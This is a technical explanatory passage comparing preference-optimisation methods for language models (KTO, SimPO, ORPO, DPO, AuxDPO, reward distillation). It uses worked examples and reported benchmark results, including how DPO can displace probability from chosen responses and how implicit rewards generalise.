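The weights λ_good and λ_bad represent loss aversion, but KTO sets both to 1 by default, which removes it. Ethayarajh and colleagues found that training usually worked best when the total weight on good examples was between 1 and 1.5 times the total on bad ones. With one good example for every ten bad ones, that means a λ_good of 10 to 15 when λ_bad is 1. So KTO usually works best with gains weighted at least as heavily as losses, whereas people tend to weight losses more heavily. The researchers suggest that producing good answers matters more than avoiding bad ones on most benchmarks, and that the balance might reverse for a task such as preventing toxic output. They also say that people almost certainly don't judge text the way they judge monetary gambles, so the psychology that inspired the loss doesn't prove it right.

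KTO does take from prospect theory a curve that flattens at both ends. If a response marked good has an implicit reward 5 below the reference point, the slope of the logistic function is 0.007, compared with 0.25 at the reference point, so KTO almost ignores the example. DPO instead gives a pair with a margin of −5 a weight of 0.99, close to the maximum. KTO's behaviour is safer when the label is wrong, but KTO may fail to learn from an example that is correctly labelled and difficult. Replacing the curve with one that stays steep for such examples, as DPO's does, cut GSM8K accuracy from 53.5% to 42.5%.

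Ethayarajh and colleagues also give a theorem about labellers who disagree. Suppose 60% prefer A to B, β is 0.1, and the reference policy generates B 100 times as often as A. The ideal DPO policy multiplies the odds of A over B by 1.5¹⁰, or about 58, so it still generates B more often, even though most labellers prefer A. By the theorem, a KTO update makes A more likely relative to B, but DPO also does this in the example. The theorem compares DPO's ideal policy with the direction of a KTO update, so it doesn't show that KTO ends up with a better policy.

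### The evidence for KTO

A result from a simpler method suggested that good-or-bad labels might be enough. Ethayarajh and colleagues ran a version of PPO on a fixed dataset, with a reward of +1 for every chosen response and −1 for every rejected one. It matched DPO on six of the seven Pythia and Llama models they tested. The exception was the largest, with 30 billion parameters.

"KTO: Model Alignment as Prospect Theoretic Optimization" compares KTO with DPO on the same models and the same human preference data. For KTO, each pair was split into two separate examples, with the chosen response marked good and the rejected one marked bad. The paper calls this conversion naive because both responses in a pair may be good, or both bad. With GPT-4 as judge, the two methods performed about equally after SFT. Without SFT, KTO did better on all three Llama models, significantly on two of them, but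 there was no significant difference on the Pythia models. Llama models trained with DPO but without SFT tended to ramble and invent whole conversations.

The largest gap between DPO and KTO was in mathematics. When each method was used to train the SFT version of Zephyr on UltraFeedback, a dataset with AI labels, the DPO model scored 40.0% on GSM8K and the KTO model scored 53.5%. Their scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, were within half a point of each other.

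Converting pairs leaves open whether KTO works on data that never came in pairs. To find out, the researchers threw away up to 90% of the good examples for Llama-7B and kept all the bad ones. This left one good example for every ten bad, and they raised λ_good to 13.33 to compensate. KTO still beat DPO trained on the full set of pairs. In a second test, Mistral-7B saw only one response per prompt from the OpenAssistant dataset, which cut the data by 72%:

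| Training | Win rate against the SFT target |
|---|---|
| DPO on pairs | 60.0% |
| KTO on all responses | 65.2% |
| KTO on one response per prompt | 63.1% |

The 90% confidence intervals are about ±3.6 points, so the last row shows that KTO did about as well as DPO, but gives only weak evidence that it did better. This result is still useful to a developer who has no preference pairs.

### SimPO and ORPO drop the reference policy

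SimPO (simple preference optimisation) scores a response by its average log-probability per token, multiplied by β. Training asks the chosen response to win by at least a set margin γ:

−log σ( β × average log π(chosen) − β × average log π(rejected) − γ )

Suppose the chosen response in the worked pair has 25 tokens and the rejected one has 20. Before training, their average log-probabilities per token are −1.60 and −1.90, so SimPO already ranks the pair correctly, even though the reference policy gives the rejected response the higher total probability. DPO's implicit reward at this point would be zero for both.

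SimPO's score measures how likely the model is to write a text, whereas the implicit reward measures how much training changed that likelihood. According to *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025), this aligns the reward ranking with the likelihood ranking at generation time, which DPO often fails to do. But SimPO's score also includes every tendency the model had before preference training, so it no longer isolates what the model learned from the labels.

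Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025), in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, note that SimPO can be seen as having a uniform reference policy, which gives every token the same probability. This policy adds the same constant per token to every response, and the constant cancels, but it doesn't draw the model being trained back towards a competent one. *Explicit Preference Optimization* concludes that developers can never train SimPO to convergence and must stop early. *ξ-DPO* (2026) analyses why β and γ are hard to set and proposes a single setting, computed from the reward gaps in the data before training. As *SimPO* (2024) acknowledges, SimPO uses less memory only than versions of DPO that don't compute the reference log-probabilities separately.

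ORPO (odds ratio preference optimisation) combines preference training with SFT. One part of its loss raises the log-probability of the chosen response, as in SFT. The other compares the log-odds of the two responses, log( p / (1 − p) ), where p is a length-normalised probability. As with SimPO, the score depends only on the current policy, not on its change from a starting point. *ORPO* (2024) reports that the method's advantage over DPO, measured by a reward model, grew with model size.

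Gorbatovski and colleagues found that merging SFT and preference training into one stage made ORPO perform worse. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on UltraFeedback and measured length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2. One-stage ORPO scored 14.8%. When they ran SFT first and then trained with only the preference part of the loss, ORPO scored 24.1%, about level with DPO's 23.4%.

### Comparisons under equal conditions

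Papers that introduce a loss usually report that it outperforms the alternatives. Independent comparisons show smaller advantages, and the results depend heavily on the settings. Mahadik, Golebiowski and Salinas (2026), in *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, found that the best DPO settings don't carry over from one dataset to another and that the best learning rate changes with model size. Ethayarajh and colleagues report that KTO usually needs a learning rate two to ten times as high as DPO's. A comparison that uses the same learning rate for every loss can therefore favour one of them by accident.

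Gorbatovski and colleagues tuned each method separately, trying at least six values of β and four learning rates. On Reddit summaries, seven of the eight losses had win rates between 90% and 93%. On general instructions with the 8-billion-parameter Llama, the losses that compare the two responses in a pair (DPO, IPO, SimPO and ORPO) scored 19.0% to 21.5% on the ArenaHard benchmark, while four losses that push each response up or down separately scored 13.5% to 17.3%. The confidence intervals of the first four overlapped.

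They suggest this happens because separate pushes use some of the network's capacity to shift all the scores for a prompt together, which doesn't improve the ranking. They did not test KTO, which also scores responses separately but differs from the losses they tested because its reference point moves.

Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, included KTO, using Qwen 2.5 models and pairs made from the models' own solutions to GSM8K problems. The accuracies on GSM8K were:

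| Training | 1.5 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the starting model | 31.2% | 75.8% |
| SFT | 54.4% | 76.4% |
| DPO | 49.1% | 83.9% |
| IPO | 52.2% | 81.4% |
| KTO | 51.2% | 80.2% |
| SimPO | 38.7% | 85.8% |

KTO's 13.5-point lead over DPO on the same benchmark didn't reappear. SimPO ranked last on the smaller model and first at 7 billion parameters, where Li attributes part of its lead to answers in exactly the format that the scoring program expected. Its poor result on the smaller model may come from its settings. Li used β = 0.1 and γ = 0.5, which set a target gap of 5 in average log-probability per token, while the gap in the worked pair is 0.49. *SimPO* mentions settings in which a β of 10 worked better.

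In a larger test on the 1.5-billion-parameter model, Li ran DPO and 19 other losses five times each, and none beat DPO by a statistically significant amount. ORPO led DPO by 4.1 points but still fell short of the strict threshold needed when testing so many losses, so the study could easily have missed real differences of two or three points. On general reasoning benchmarks, all the methods in the main comparison scored within half a point of one another.

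*Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) likewise found that KTO failed to beat DPO on Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, though it ran KTO as a baseline for its own method. There is therefore little reason to expect a large gain from switching from DPO to IPO or KTO on paired data. KTO's clearest advantage is that it can train on unpaired data, which DPO can't use.

### What each method needs

*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) classifies these losses by their preference model, their data and whether they use a reference policy. The assumptions that each one makes about the labels differ as well:

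| Method | Data | Reference policy | Preference model | Assumption about the labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Pairs | Yes | Bradley-Terry | Score gaps explain the choices; an uncontradicted label implies an unlimited gap |
| IPO | Pairs | Yes | None; uses win probabilities | Every label calls for the same finite gap |
| KTO | Single responses, good or bad | Yes | Value function adapted from prospect theory | "Good" means the same on every prompt; labels that fit very badly are probably noise |
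| SimPO | Pairs | No | Bradley-Terry with a required margin | The chosen response should be more probable per token by at least that margin |
| ORPO | Pairs | No | Logistic function of the log-odds gap | The chosen response is good enough to imitate |

All five methods rely on someone or something to judge which responses are better or worse, and none has a way to check those judgements. If a labeller swapped the labels throughout a dataset, each loss would train the opposite preference.

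## When the implicit reward differs from the reward behind the labels

In DPO's derivation, one policy solves two problems. It predicts the labellers' choices best, and it earns the most reward after the KL penalty. DPO and RLHF therefore reach the same policy if they share β and the reference policy, and if all of these conditions hold:

- Labellers choose between responses as the Bradley-Terry model predicts.
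- The data reveal the exact preference probability for every compared pair, and the comparisons connect all possible responses to a prompt. If labellers compare A with B and C with D but nothing across the two pairs, the labels can't show whether A is better than C.
- The policy can represent any distribution over responses, and the reward model can represent the true reward.
- Training finds the minimum of each loss.

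No real training run meets all of these conditions. A network that isn't flexible enough can learn the wrong ranking even from perfect labels, and training on a dataset with only one label per pair can leave good responses with almost no probability.

### A network that can't express the true reward

Because a real network has a limited number of weights, most reward functions match no setting of them. Gopalan and colleagues prove that when the true reward is one of these, DPO settles on the expressible reward that minimises

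sum over compared pairs of n × KL(true preference probability ‖ predicted preference probability)

where n is the number of times the dataset compares the pair. If the network can express the true reward, every term reaches zero and n has no effect. Otherwise, the pairs with the most comparisons get the closest fit, and other pairs can end up in the wrong order.

Their example has three responses with true rewards of 2, 3 and 1. The policy has a single weight, θ, and gives the responses probabilities proportional to e^θ, e^−θ and 1. The reference policy has θ = 0, so each response starts with probability 1/3 and the expected reward is 2. Apart from a shared constant, the implicit rewards are βθ, −βθ and 0. The implicit reward of response 3 is therefore always halfway between the other two, although its true reward is the lowest, so no value of θ gives the true order.

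Suppose β is 2 and nearly all the comparisons are between responses 1 and 3. Their rewards differ by 1, so labellers prefer response 1 73% of the time. DPO matches this almost exactly by setting θ to 0.5, but a higher θ also lowers the probability of response 2, the best of the three. Other mixes of comparisons give different policies:

| Training | θ | Probabilities of responses 1, 2, 3 | Expected reward | Reward minus KL penalty |
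|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (reference policy) | 0 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| DPO, mostly 1 against 3 | 0.50 | 0.51, 0.19, 0.31 | 1.88 | 1.72 |
| DPO, mostly 1 against 2 | −0.25 | 0.25, 0.42, 0.33 | 2.09 | 2.05 |
| DPO, mostly 2 against 3 | −1.00 | 0.09, 0.67, 0.24 | 2.42 | 1.89 |
| DPO, all pairs equally | −0.21 | 0.27, 0.41, 0.33 | 2.08 | 2.05 |
| RLHF with the true reward | −0.33 | 0.23, 0.45, 0.32 | 2.13 | 2.06 |

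In the second row, DPO has made the policy worse than it was before training, even with unlimited clean labels. RLHF can't make the policy worse if its reward model is accurate. Keeping the reference policy is always an option and incurs no KL penalty, so RLHF moves away from it only if the gain in reward exceeds the penalty.

A policy with one weight is an extreme case. Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024) point out in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* that real policies have billions of weights, far more than a preference dataset has pairs. They can often fit all their training pairs at once, and then the counts matter much less. The problem should be worst when developers train only a small part of a network.

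RLHF has a similar problem when the policy could express the right answer but the reward model can't. According to *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (2025), it then does worse than DPO because the reward model loses information that the labels contained. The paper considers the opposite case more likely in practice. A policy has to get every token's probability right, which is harder than scoring whole responses, so a small reward model often suffices where a small policy would not.

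### AuxDPO

Gopalan and colleagues propose a remedy, AuxDPO, which gives each training response an extra adjustable number, δ. The loss on a pair becomes

−log σ( reward margin + δ(chosen) − δ(rejected) )

The δ values account for the part of the reward that the network can't express, and developers discard them after training. Without restrictions, they could fit all the labels by themselves, and the policy would learn nothing. AuxDPO therefore permits only values for which adding them to the reward would leave RLHF's best policy unchanged. In large models, it enforces this restriction approximately, through a penalty computed on each small batch.

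In the three-response example, the restriction makes δ equal for responses 1 and 2 but lets it differ for response 3. Subtracting 1 from every true reward gives 1, 2 and 0, which are the sums of implicit rewards of −0.5, 0.5 and 0 and δ values of 1.5, 1.5 and 0. At β = 2, these implicit rewards correspond to θ = −0.25, regardless of which pairs the labellers compared most. Exact RLHF gives θ = −0.33. The two differ because AuxDPO relies on an approximation that is accurate only when β is large enough to keep the policy near its starting point.

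The researchers tested the method on MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions with ten options each. They trained Llama 3.1 8B either on general preference pairs from UltraFeedback or on pairs made from other MMLU-Pro questions, with the correct answer as the chosen response. DPOP in the table is a DPO variant that penalises lowering the probability of the chosen response.

| Training data | Before training | DPO | IPO | DPOP | AuxDPO |
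|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 25.4% | 27.1% | 31.7% | 32.6% | 39.3% |
| MMLU-Pro questions | 25.4% | 46.6% | 47.2% | 48.3% | 52.0% |

AuxDPO also gained the most in all but one of the tests of whether three models ranked the better response higher. The exception was the MMLU-Pro test of a 1-billion-parameter Llama trained on UltraFeedback, where IPO did better.

These gains are large, but they don't establish that misspecification caused DPO's losses, because AuxDPO's extra number for each response could also compensate for wrong labels. A better clue is that AuxDPO had a significant advantage over DPO when the researchers trained only the last layer or a small adapter, as the theory predicts for networks with few trainable parameters.

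### A reference policy that favours the rejected response

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, blame the reference policy. Take the log-probability of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one, and call it the gap. The formula for the optimal policy gives

optimal gap = reference gap + (reward difference / β)

If the reference policy strongly favours the rejected response, the optimal gap can stay negative, and then even RLHF's best policy produces the rejected response more often than the preferred one. The paper's central theorem is that DPO and RLHF have equivalent objectives if and only if this does not happen for any pair in the dataset.

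The algebra doesn't support this. Suppose 80% of labellers prefer the chosen response, so the reward difference is 1.39, and let β be 0.1 and the reference gap −20. The optimal gap is −20 + 13.9, or −6.1. With exact preference probabilities, DPO's average loss at a reward margin of m is

0.8 × [ −log σ(m) ] + 0.2 × [ −log σ(−m) ]

The derivative of the loss with respect to m is σ(m) − 0.8, which is zero at m = 1.39. This margin gives a gap of −6.1, the same as under RLHF, and does not depend on the reference gap. Making the two responses equally probable would require a margin of 2, which would raise the loss from 0.500 to 0.527.

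Yang and colleagues concede in an appendix that DPO's substitution is valid whatever the sign of the gap. They argue that the objectives still differ because the DPO loss falls whenever the gap widens. To prove this, they start from RLHF's optimal policy, widen one gap slightly and show that the loss goes down. But they count only the labels that favour the chosen response, leaving out the other 20%, and they never use the sign of the gap. The same steps would therefore show that DPO and RLHF disagree even on pairs that meet the condition, which contradicts the other half of the theorem.

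The claim is better supported when data are finite. With one label per pair, DPO's target margin is infinite, which is the objection behind IPO, whereas a regularised reward model keeps RLHF's target margin finite. But the two methods differ in this way on every such pair, including those where the reference policy already favours the chosen response.

The reference gap matters when optimisation is imperfect. With a gap of −20, a pair's weight in the gradient falls from 0.50 to 0.12 by the time the two responses are equally probable, and with a gap of −47 it falls to 0.009. Training can therefore end with a low loss while the policy still favours the rejected response on many pairs. The gradient on such a pair is weak but still points towards the chosen response, so Yang and colleagues go too far in describing policies as trapped in this region. The loss curve doesn't show which response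 is more probable, so a developer who wants the chosen response to become the more probable one has to track the probabilities directly.

Yang and colleagues found that 45.5% of pairs violated their condition for Llama-3-8B-Instruct at β = 0.1. This is close to the share of pairs on which the reference policy gives the rejected response the higher total probability, because the reference gaps had a standard deviation of 46.7 while the reward term added only 0.20 on average. At this β, that average corresponds to a reward difference of 0.02 and a predicted preference of 50.5% for the chosen response. Either the labels were nearly random, or the scores used for the estimate were not on the Bradley-Terry scale.

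Constrained preference optimisation (CPO) subtracts an amount from the reward margin, so that the policy has to favour the chosen response more strongly before the loss becomes small. The amount is proportional to the sum of 1/ref(chosen) and 1/ref(rejected). As written, this sum would be about 10¹⁷ for whole responses with log-probabilities near −40, so the experiments presumably rescale the probabilities.

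To create bad reference policies, the researchers fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the rejected responses from part of the dataset. They then ran DPO or CPO on the remaining pairs and measured length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2:

| Share of the data used to spoil the reference policy | DPO | CPO |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 17.2% | 27.6% |
| 30% | 15.5% | 27.4% |
| 40% | 16.0% | 24.3% |

CPO clearly did better, but its score also fell from the 34.0% it achieved with the normal reference policy under the same judge. A simpler fix, which replaced every negative reference gap with zero before running DPO, scored 23.9% with the normal reference policy. That fix also stops a pair from reaching a low loss while the rejected response is more probable, so CPO's lead must come largely from something else. The experiments are useful evidence that DPO recovers poorly from a bad starting model,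 but they don't show that the theorem holds.

### When both responses become less likely

Training can reach the same reward margin as in the earlier worked pair even if both responses become much less likely. Suppose the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses move from −40 and −38 to −45 and −47, instead of to −39 and −41. At β = 0.1 the margin is still 0.4, but the chosen response is now about 148 times less likely than before training, and the rejected one about 8,100 times less likely. The lost probability has moved to other responses, and the dataset may contain no judgements of them.

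Chosen responses can lose probability even while training reduces the loss, which *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) calls likelihood displacement. Displacement isn't always a mistake. In the earlier example with responses A, B and C, the exact optimum lowered B's probability from 0.300 to 0.292, even though B beats A, because C was better still. The paper calls displacement benign when the probability moves to responses about as good as the chosen one, and catastrophic when it moves to much worse ones.

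Their simplest experiment used prompts that contain a statement and ask whether the model agrees, with one-token answers. After a round of SFT on the preferred answers, they ran DPO on a single prompt and recorded the largest fall in the chosen token's probability, averaged over ten prompts:

| Model | Chosen token | Rejected token | Probability of chosen token | Notable tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
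| OLMo-1B | No | Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | Yes |
| Gemma-2B | No | Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | yes, Yeah |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure | Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | Maybe, No, Never |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes | No | 0.99 → 0.03 | other spellings of Yes |

The change in the last row is harmless, because the model only switched to tokens such as "yes" in lower case. In the other rows, some probability also went to variants of the chosen word, but training the model to output "No" instead of "Never" made it more likely to output "Yes". Similar results occurred with IPO and with models that had skipped SFT.

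This follows from how a network predicts the next token. The network represents the text so far as a list of numbers, called the hidden vector, and stores another vector for each token in the vocabulary. The better a token's vector lines up with the hidden vector, the more probable the token is. A DPO step moves the hidden vector in the direction of the chosen token's vector minus the rejected token's vector. When the two tokens are similar, the subtraction removes most of what their vectors share.

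In an invented example, each token is represented by two numbers, the first of which stands for agreement. Let "No" be (−2, 1), "Never" (−3, 0) and "Yes" (2, 1), and suppose "No" is labelled as preferred to "Never". "No" minus "Never" is (1, 1), which points towards agreement because "No" is the milder refusal. A step in this direction changes each token's score by the dot product of its vector with (1, 1), which is −1 for "No", −3 for "Never" and +3 for "Yes". "No" gains 2 on "Never", as intended, but "Yes" gains 4 on "No". If training continues in this direction, "Yes" eventually gets nearly all the probability.

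For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derived the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. It adds up the hidden vectors along each response, multiplies the two sums together as in the example, and subtracts the squared length of the chosen response's sum. A high score means that the network represents the two responses similarly. Their analysis makes the simplifying assumption that hidden vectors can be adjusted freely, so the score needed an empirical test.

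When models were trained on five separate groups of 512 UltraFeedback pairs, sorted from lowest to highest CHES score, the order of the groups matched the severity of displacement perfectly for every model. Training on the highest-scoring groups severely reduced the probability of chosen responses, while training on the lowest-scoring groups increased it. The edit distance between the two responses in a pair did not predict displacement, so responses with different wording can still cause it.

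### Refusal training that reduced refusals

Displacement can cause safety training to make a model less safe. Razin and colleagues took two chat models that already refused most unsafe requests and tried to make them refuse more. For each unsafe prompt in the SORRY-Bench benchmark, each model wrote two responses, and a judge model classified each response as a refusal or not. A refusal was preferred to a non-refusal, and when both responses were of the same type, a reward model chose the preferred one.

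| Model | Refusal rate before DPO | Refusal rate after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B-IT | 80.5% | 54.8% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 74.4% | 33.4% |

These rates are for the training prompts, and the fall on held-out prompts was similar. The training had no competing goal, such as helpfulness, that could explain the result. For more than 70% of the prompts, both responses were refusals, so the model was mostly trained to prefer one refusal over another. As in the "No" and "Never" experiment, training shifted probability from both responses to the opposite kind of answer. After training, the model complied with some prompts that it had refused twice before.

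Training only on pairs with two non-refusals also reduced refusals, so the refusal pairs were not the only cause. In the harmful pairs, both responses were of the same type, which usually gave them a high CHES score.

The experiment used small models and a dataset with an unusually high share of near-identical pairs. DPO often improves general instruction following, which suggests, as Razin and colleagues note, that displacement is often benign in that setting. But similar data is easy to produce, since anyone who samples pairs from a model that already behaves fairly well will get many in which both responses do the same thing.

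Three changes prevented the damage. Adding an SFT term to the loss, which directly raises the probability of the chosen response, stopped refusal rates from falling. Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores raised refusal rates further than the SFT term did. Keeping up to 15% worked about as well, but beyond that refusal rates fell again. Discarding 95% of a dataset is easier to accept for a narrow goal such as refusal than for general training, where the discarded pairs may teach something else. The third change was to train on the benchmark's own responses, which came from a varied set of models and had human labels, and this produced no displacement.

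### Distilling an explicit reward model

Fisch and colleagues show that displacement can be extreme even at the minimum of the DPO loss. They assume that each response appears in only one pair, each pair has one label, and the policy can set every response's probability separately. The loss then approaches its minimum whenever the rejected responses approach zero probability and the chosen ones keep any nonzero probability. For example, suppose the reference policy gives the chosen and rejected responses probability 0.3 each and gives 0.4 to a third, unlabelled response, which could be gibberish. A trained policy that gives the chosen response 0.001, the rejected one 10⁻⁵⁰ and the unlabelled one almost 1 has a loss of about 0.00002 at β = 0.1. Changing β affects how fast training approaches such a policy but doesn't rule it out.

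They also analyse a simple language model that ignores word order. In that model, DPO shifts probability from the chosen response towards strings that repeat whichever word most distinguishes the chosen response from the rejected one. The shift is fastest when the two responses are similar, which agrees with Razin and colleagues' results on real networks.

Their remedy brings back the explicit reward model but not reinforcement learning. Developers first train a reward model on the preference pairs, then train the policy to reproduce its score differences:

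( score of chosen − score of rejected − reward margin )²

If the reward model scores the chosen response 0.25 higher than the rejected one and the policy's margin is 0.4, the loss is 0.0225 and training shrinks the margin. The target margin, here 0.25, is always finite. Developers can compute all the scores in advance, the policy generates no text during training, and the reward model can be larger than the policy. The method also works on unlabelled pairs, because the loss uses scores instead of labels. IPO is the special case in which every pair has the same target.

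Fisch and colleagues prove that this distillation reaches RLHF's best policy for the given scores if the training pairs cover all possible responses, but no dataset does. On a single pair, the loss still depends only on the difference between the two responses' log-probabilities, so −45 and −47 fit as well as −39 and −41. Distillation removes the infinite targets but doesn't by itself keep the chosen response probable.

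A further term addresses this by penalising KL(reference policy ‖ policy), which averages over the reference policy's responses. The penalty grows without limit as the trained policy's probability of producing any of those responses falls towards zero. The KL penalty in RLHF averages over the trained policy's responses instead, so it penalises such losses far less. Fisch and colleagues call the combined method pessimistic because it is equivalent to optimising for the worst case among several reward models that fit the data about equally well. The penalty also works with the ordinary DPO loss.

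They tested these methods on Reddit summaries, deliberately adding a length bias to the preference data. A reward model relabelled all the pairs and served as the true reward. They then selected training sets of 30,000 pairs in which the longer summary won between 20% and 80% of the time. On data without an added length bias, distillation performed about as well as DPO and IPO. On biased data it did significantly better, particularly with the pessimistic penalty. One version used five reward models, each trained on data with a different length bias. This helps a developer who already suspects a length bias, but someone who doesn't know which bias the labels contain can't deliberately build such a set.

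## How well the implicit reward ranks unfamiliar responses

A policy can fit almost all of its training pairs and still rank new responses badly. To test for this, researchers train two reward models from the same language model on the same pairs with the same loss. One is the implicit reward. The other is an explicit reward model, which computes a score by multiplying the network's hidden vector at the end of the response by a list of learned weights. They then count how often each model scores the chosen response above the rejected one on new pairs. A tie counts as half, so guessing gives an accuracy of 50%.

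The test measures the implicit reward, not the policy's raw probabilities, which can still favour the rejected response.

### A small but consistent gap

Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, made the first systematic comparison of implicit and explicit reward models. They trained Gemma-2B, Gemma-7B and Mistral-7B on one of three preference datasets, then tested each model on held-out pairs from that dataset and on five other datasets. Both kinds of reward model fitted the training data about equally well. The explicit model was more accurate in only 52% of the experiments on held-out pairs from the same dataset, but in over 90% of those on other datasets.

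Two more settings changed either the prompts or the responses, but not both. In the first, Gemma-2B learned from Reddit summaries and then ranked news summaries judged by the same labellers. In the second, the prompts still came from UltraFeedback, but two versions of Llama-3-8B wrote new responses and GPT-4 labelled them. The implicit reward did worse in both. Across all five settings, Lin and colleagues found that its accuracy fell by 3% on average and 7% at most.

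Every experiment used training settings chosen using UltraFeedback alone. The best DPO settings vary between datasets, so some of the gap could come from poor tuning on the other three training sets.

Later work on a harder benchmark found a wider gap. Zhou and Li (2026), in *RMGAP*, had language models write four responses to each question in different styles, and then rewrite the question so that only one style fitted. For example, a request for a precise legal definition of armed robbery calls for a different answer from a request to explain it to teenagers. They compared two released models built on the same 8-billion-parameter network, Tulu 3:

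| Test | Guessing | Explicit reward model | DPO's implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking two responses | 50% | 62.7% | 55.4% |
| Picking the best of four | 25% | 39.3% | 31.1% |

### Why exact wording matters to the implicit reward

Razin, Lin and colleagues offer an explanation in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025, presented at ICLR 2026). They calculate how one training step on a preference pair changes the reward of another response. To simplify the algebra, they freeze the hidden vectors. Training can then change only the final weights of the explicit model or, for the implicit reward, the vectors that the network stores for each token in its vocabulary.

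For the explicit model, the result is short:

change in reward = η × w × ⟨ h(new), h(chosen) − h(rejected) ⟩

Here η is the learning rate, w is the pair's weight in the DPO gradient, h is the hidden vector after the whole response, and the angle brackets denote a dot product. The new response gains reward if its hidden vector has a larger dot product with that of the chosen response than with that of the rejected one. Its wording affects this change only through its hidden vector. Networks tend to give similar hidden vectors to texts with similar meanings, so training on one response can change the reward of another that shares none of its words.

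For the implicit reward, the change depends on every pair of positions in the two texts:

change in reward ≈ η × β² × w × [ S(chosen) − S(rejected) ]

S(v) = sum over k and l of ρ(k, l) × ⟨ h(new, before token k), h(v, before token l) ⟩

In S(v), v is the chosen or the rejected response, k runs over the tokens of the new response and l over those of v. The factor ρ depends on the tokens themselves:

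ρ(k, l) = same − p − q + overlap

The first term, "same", is 1 if the two tokens are identical and 0 otherwise. Here, p is the probability of the new response's token at the other position, and q is the probability of the other token at the new response's position. The overlap is large when the network predicts similar next tokens at both positions.

ρ is always positive when the tokens are identical, but it can be negative when they differ, especially if each would have been a likely choice in the other's place. Such tokens are often different ways to say the same thing, so training on a chosen response can lower the reward of its paraphrase.

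An invented example shows the difference. A prompt has four one-word answers, and the model gives "yes" and "sure" a probability of 0.3 each and "no" and "never" 0.2 each. The hidden vectors after these answers are (2, 1) for "yes", (3, 0) for "sure", (−2, 1) for "no" and (−3, 0) for "never". The training pair prefers "yes" to "no". Leaving out the constant factors in each formula, one step has these effects:

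| Answer | Role in training | Change in explicit reward | Change in implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | Chosen | +8 | +0.9 |
| no | Rejected | −8 | −1.1 |
| sure | None | +12 | −0.1 |
| never | None | −12 | −0.1 |

Both methods learn the training pair. The explicit model also learns to rank "sure" above "never", since the hidden vector for "sure" resembles the one for "yes". Because "yes" gains more probability than "no" loses, the implicit reward of both unseen words falls by the same small amount, so it still doesn't rank one above the other.

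Theorem 2 of the paper generalises this under restrictive assumptions: the hidden vectors stay frozen, every training response is a single token, both models can rank all the training pairs correctly, and the learning rate is small enough. If the test responses are single tokens that never occurred in training, the implicit reward's accuracy on them is exactly 50% throughout training, however informative the hidden vectors are. This is because training adjusts only the stored vectors of tokens that appear in the pairs, so the difference in reward between two unseen tokens stays at zero.

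Under the same assumptions, the explicit model can succeed. Its weights turn towards the direction that separates the chosen from the rejected hidden vectors by the widest margin. It eventually ranks correctly every test pair that this direction does. These may be all the test pairs or very few, depending on how well the frozen network represents the responses.

The theorem doesn't predict total failure in practice, because real responses share most of their common tokens and real training also changes the hidden vectors. Razin and colleagues also cite a proof by Im and Li that, in a similarly simplified setting, the implicit reward can generalise well to new prompts if the responses are the ones used in training, so the weakness is specific to new wording.

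### The paraphrase test

To test the idea when all of the network's weights are trained, Razin and colleagues trained four models with 1 billion to 1.5 billion parameters on prompts that ask whether the model agrees with a statement. Chosen responses expressed agreement, such as "In my view, the answer is yes", and rejected responses expressed disagreement, such as "My judgement: never". They then tested the models on responses that expressed the same meanings in different words, such as "My response would be absolutely" and "I lean toward nope".

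| Responses | Prompts | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Training and new | 100% | 100% |
| Paraphrased | Training | 100% | 2.2% |
| Paraphrased | New | 100% | 1.9% |

An accuracy of 2% is far worse than guessing, so the implicit reward had learned something that carried over to the paraphrases but ranked them in the wrong order. The wording of the responses probably contributed. Two of the four rejected training responses begin with "My" and none of the chosen ones do, while both agreeing paraphrases begin with "My". A reward that had learned to penalise this opening would give the correct answers lower scores. Relying on such a superficial cue would fit the theory, but the shared opening makes the near-total reversal a poor guide to how the implicit reward treats paraphrases in general.

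### Chat, mathematics and code

A more realistic experiment used six models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, with 1 billion to 8 billion parameters. Razin and colleagues trained both kinds of reward on 2,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, a general chat dataset, or on 1,000 pairs of solutions from RewardMATH, a mathematics dataset. GPT-4.1 paraphrased the UltraFeedback test responses and translated them into French and Spanish. A check by hand found that 39 of 40 paraphrases kept the original meaning. Two further tests came from RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models. The average accuracies were:

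| Training data | Test data | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | UltraFeedback, held out | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| UltraFeedback | UltraFeedback, paraphrased | 68.7% | 57.9% |
| UltraFeedback | UltraFeedback, in French | 64.5% | 61.6% |
| UltraFeedback | UltraFeedback, in Spanish | 66.2% | 61.2% |
| UltraFeedback | RewardMATH | 59.4% | 59.3% |
| UltraFeedback | RewardBench mathematics | 51.3% | 73.7% |
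| UltraFeedback | RewardBench code | 75.4% | 83.0% |
| RewardMATH | RewardMATH, held out | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| RewardMATH | RewardBench mathematics | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| RewardMATH | RewardBench code | 60.4% | 74.0% |

The explicit model was better when the test kept the subject of the training data and changed the wording. When the subject changed, the implicit reward did as well or better, and it won on code after either kind of training. The RewardBench mathematics test gave opposite results depending on the training data. (After training on RewardMATH, both rewards scored below 50% on all the UltraFeedback tests, so those results say little about which is better.)

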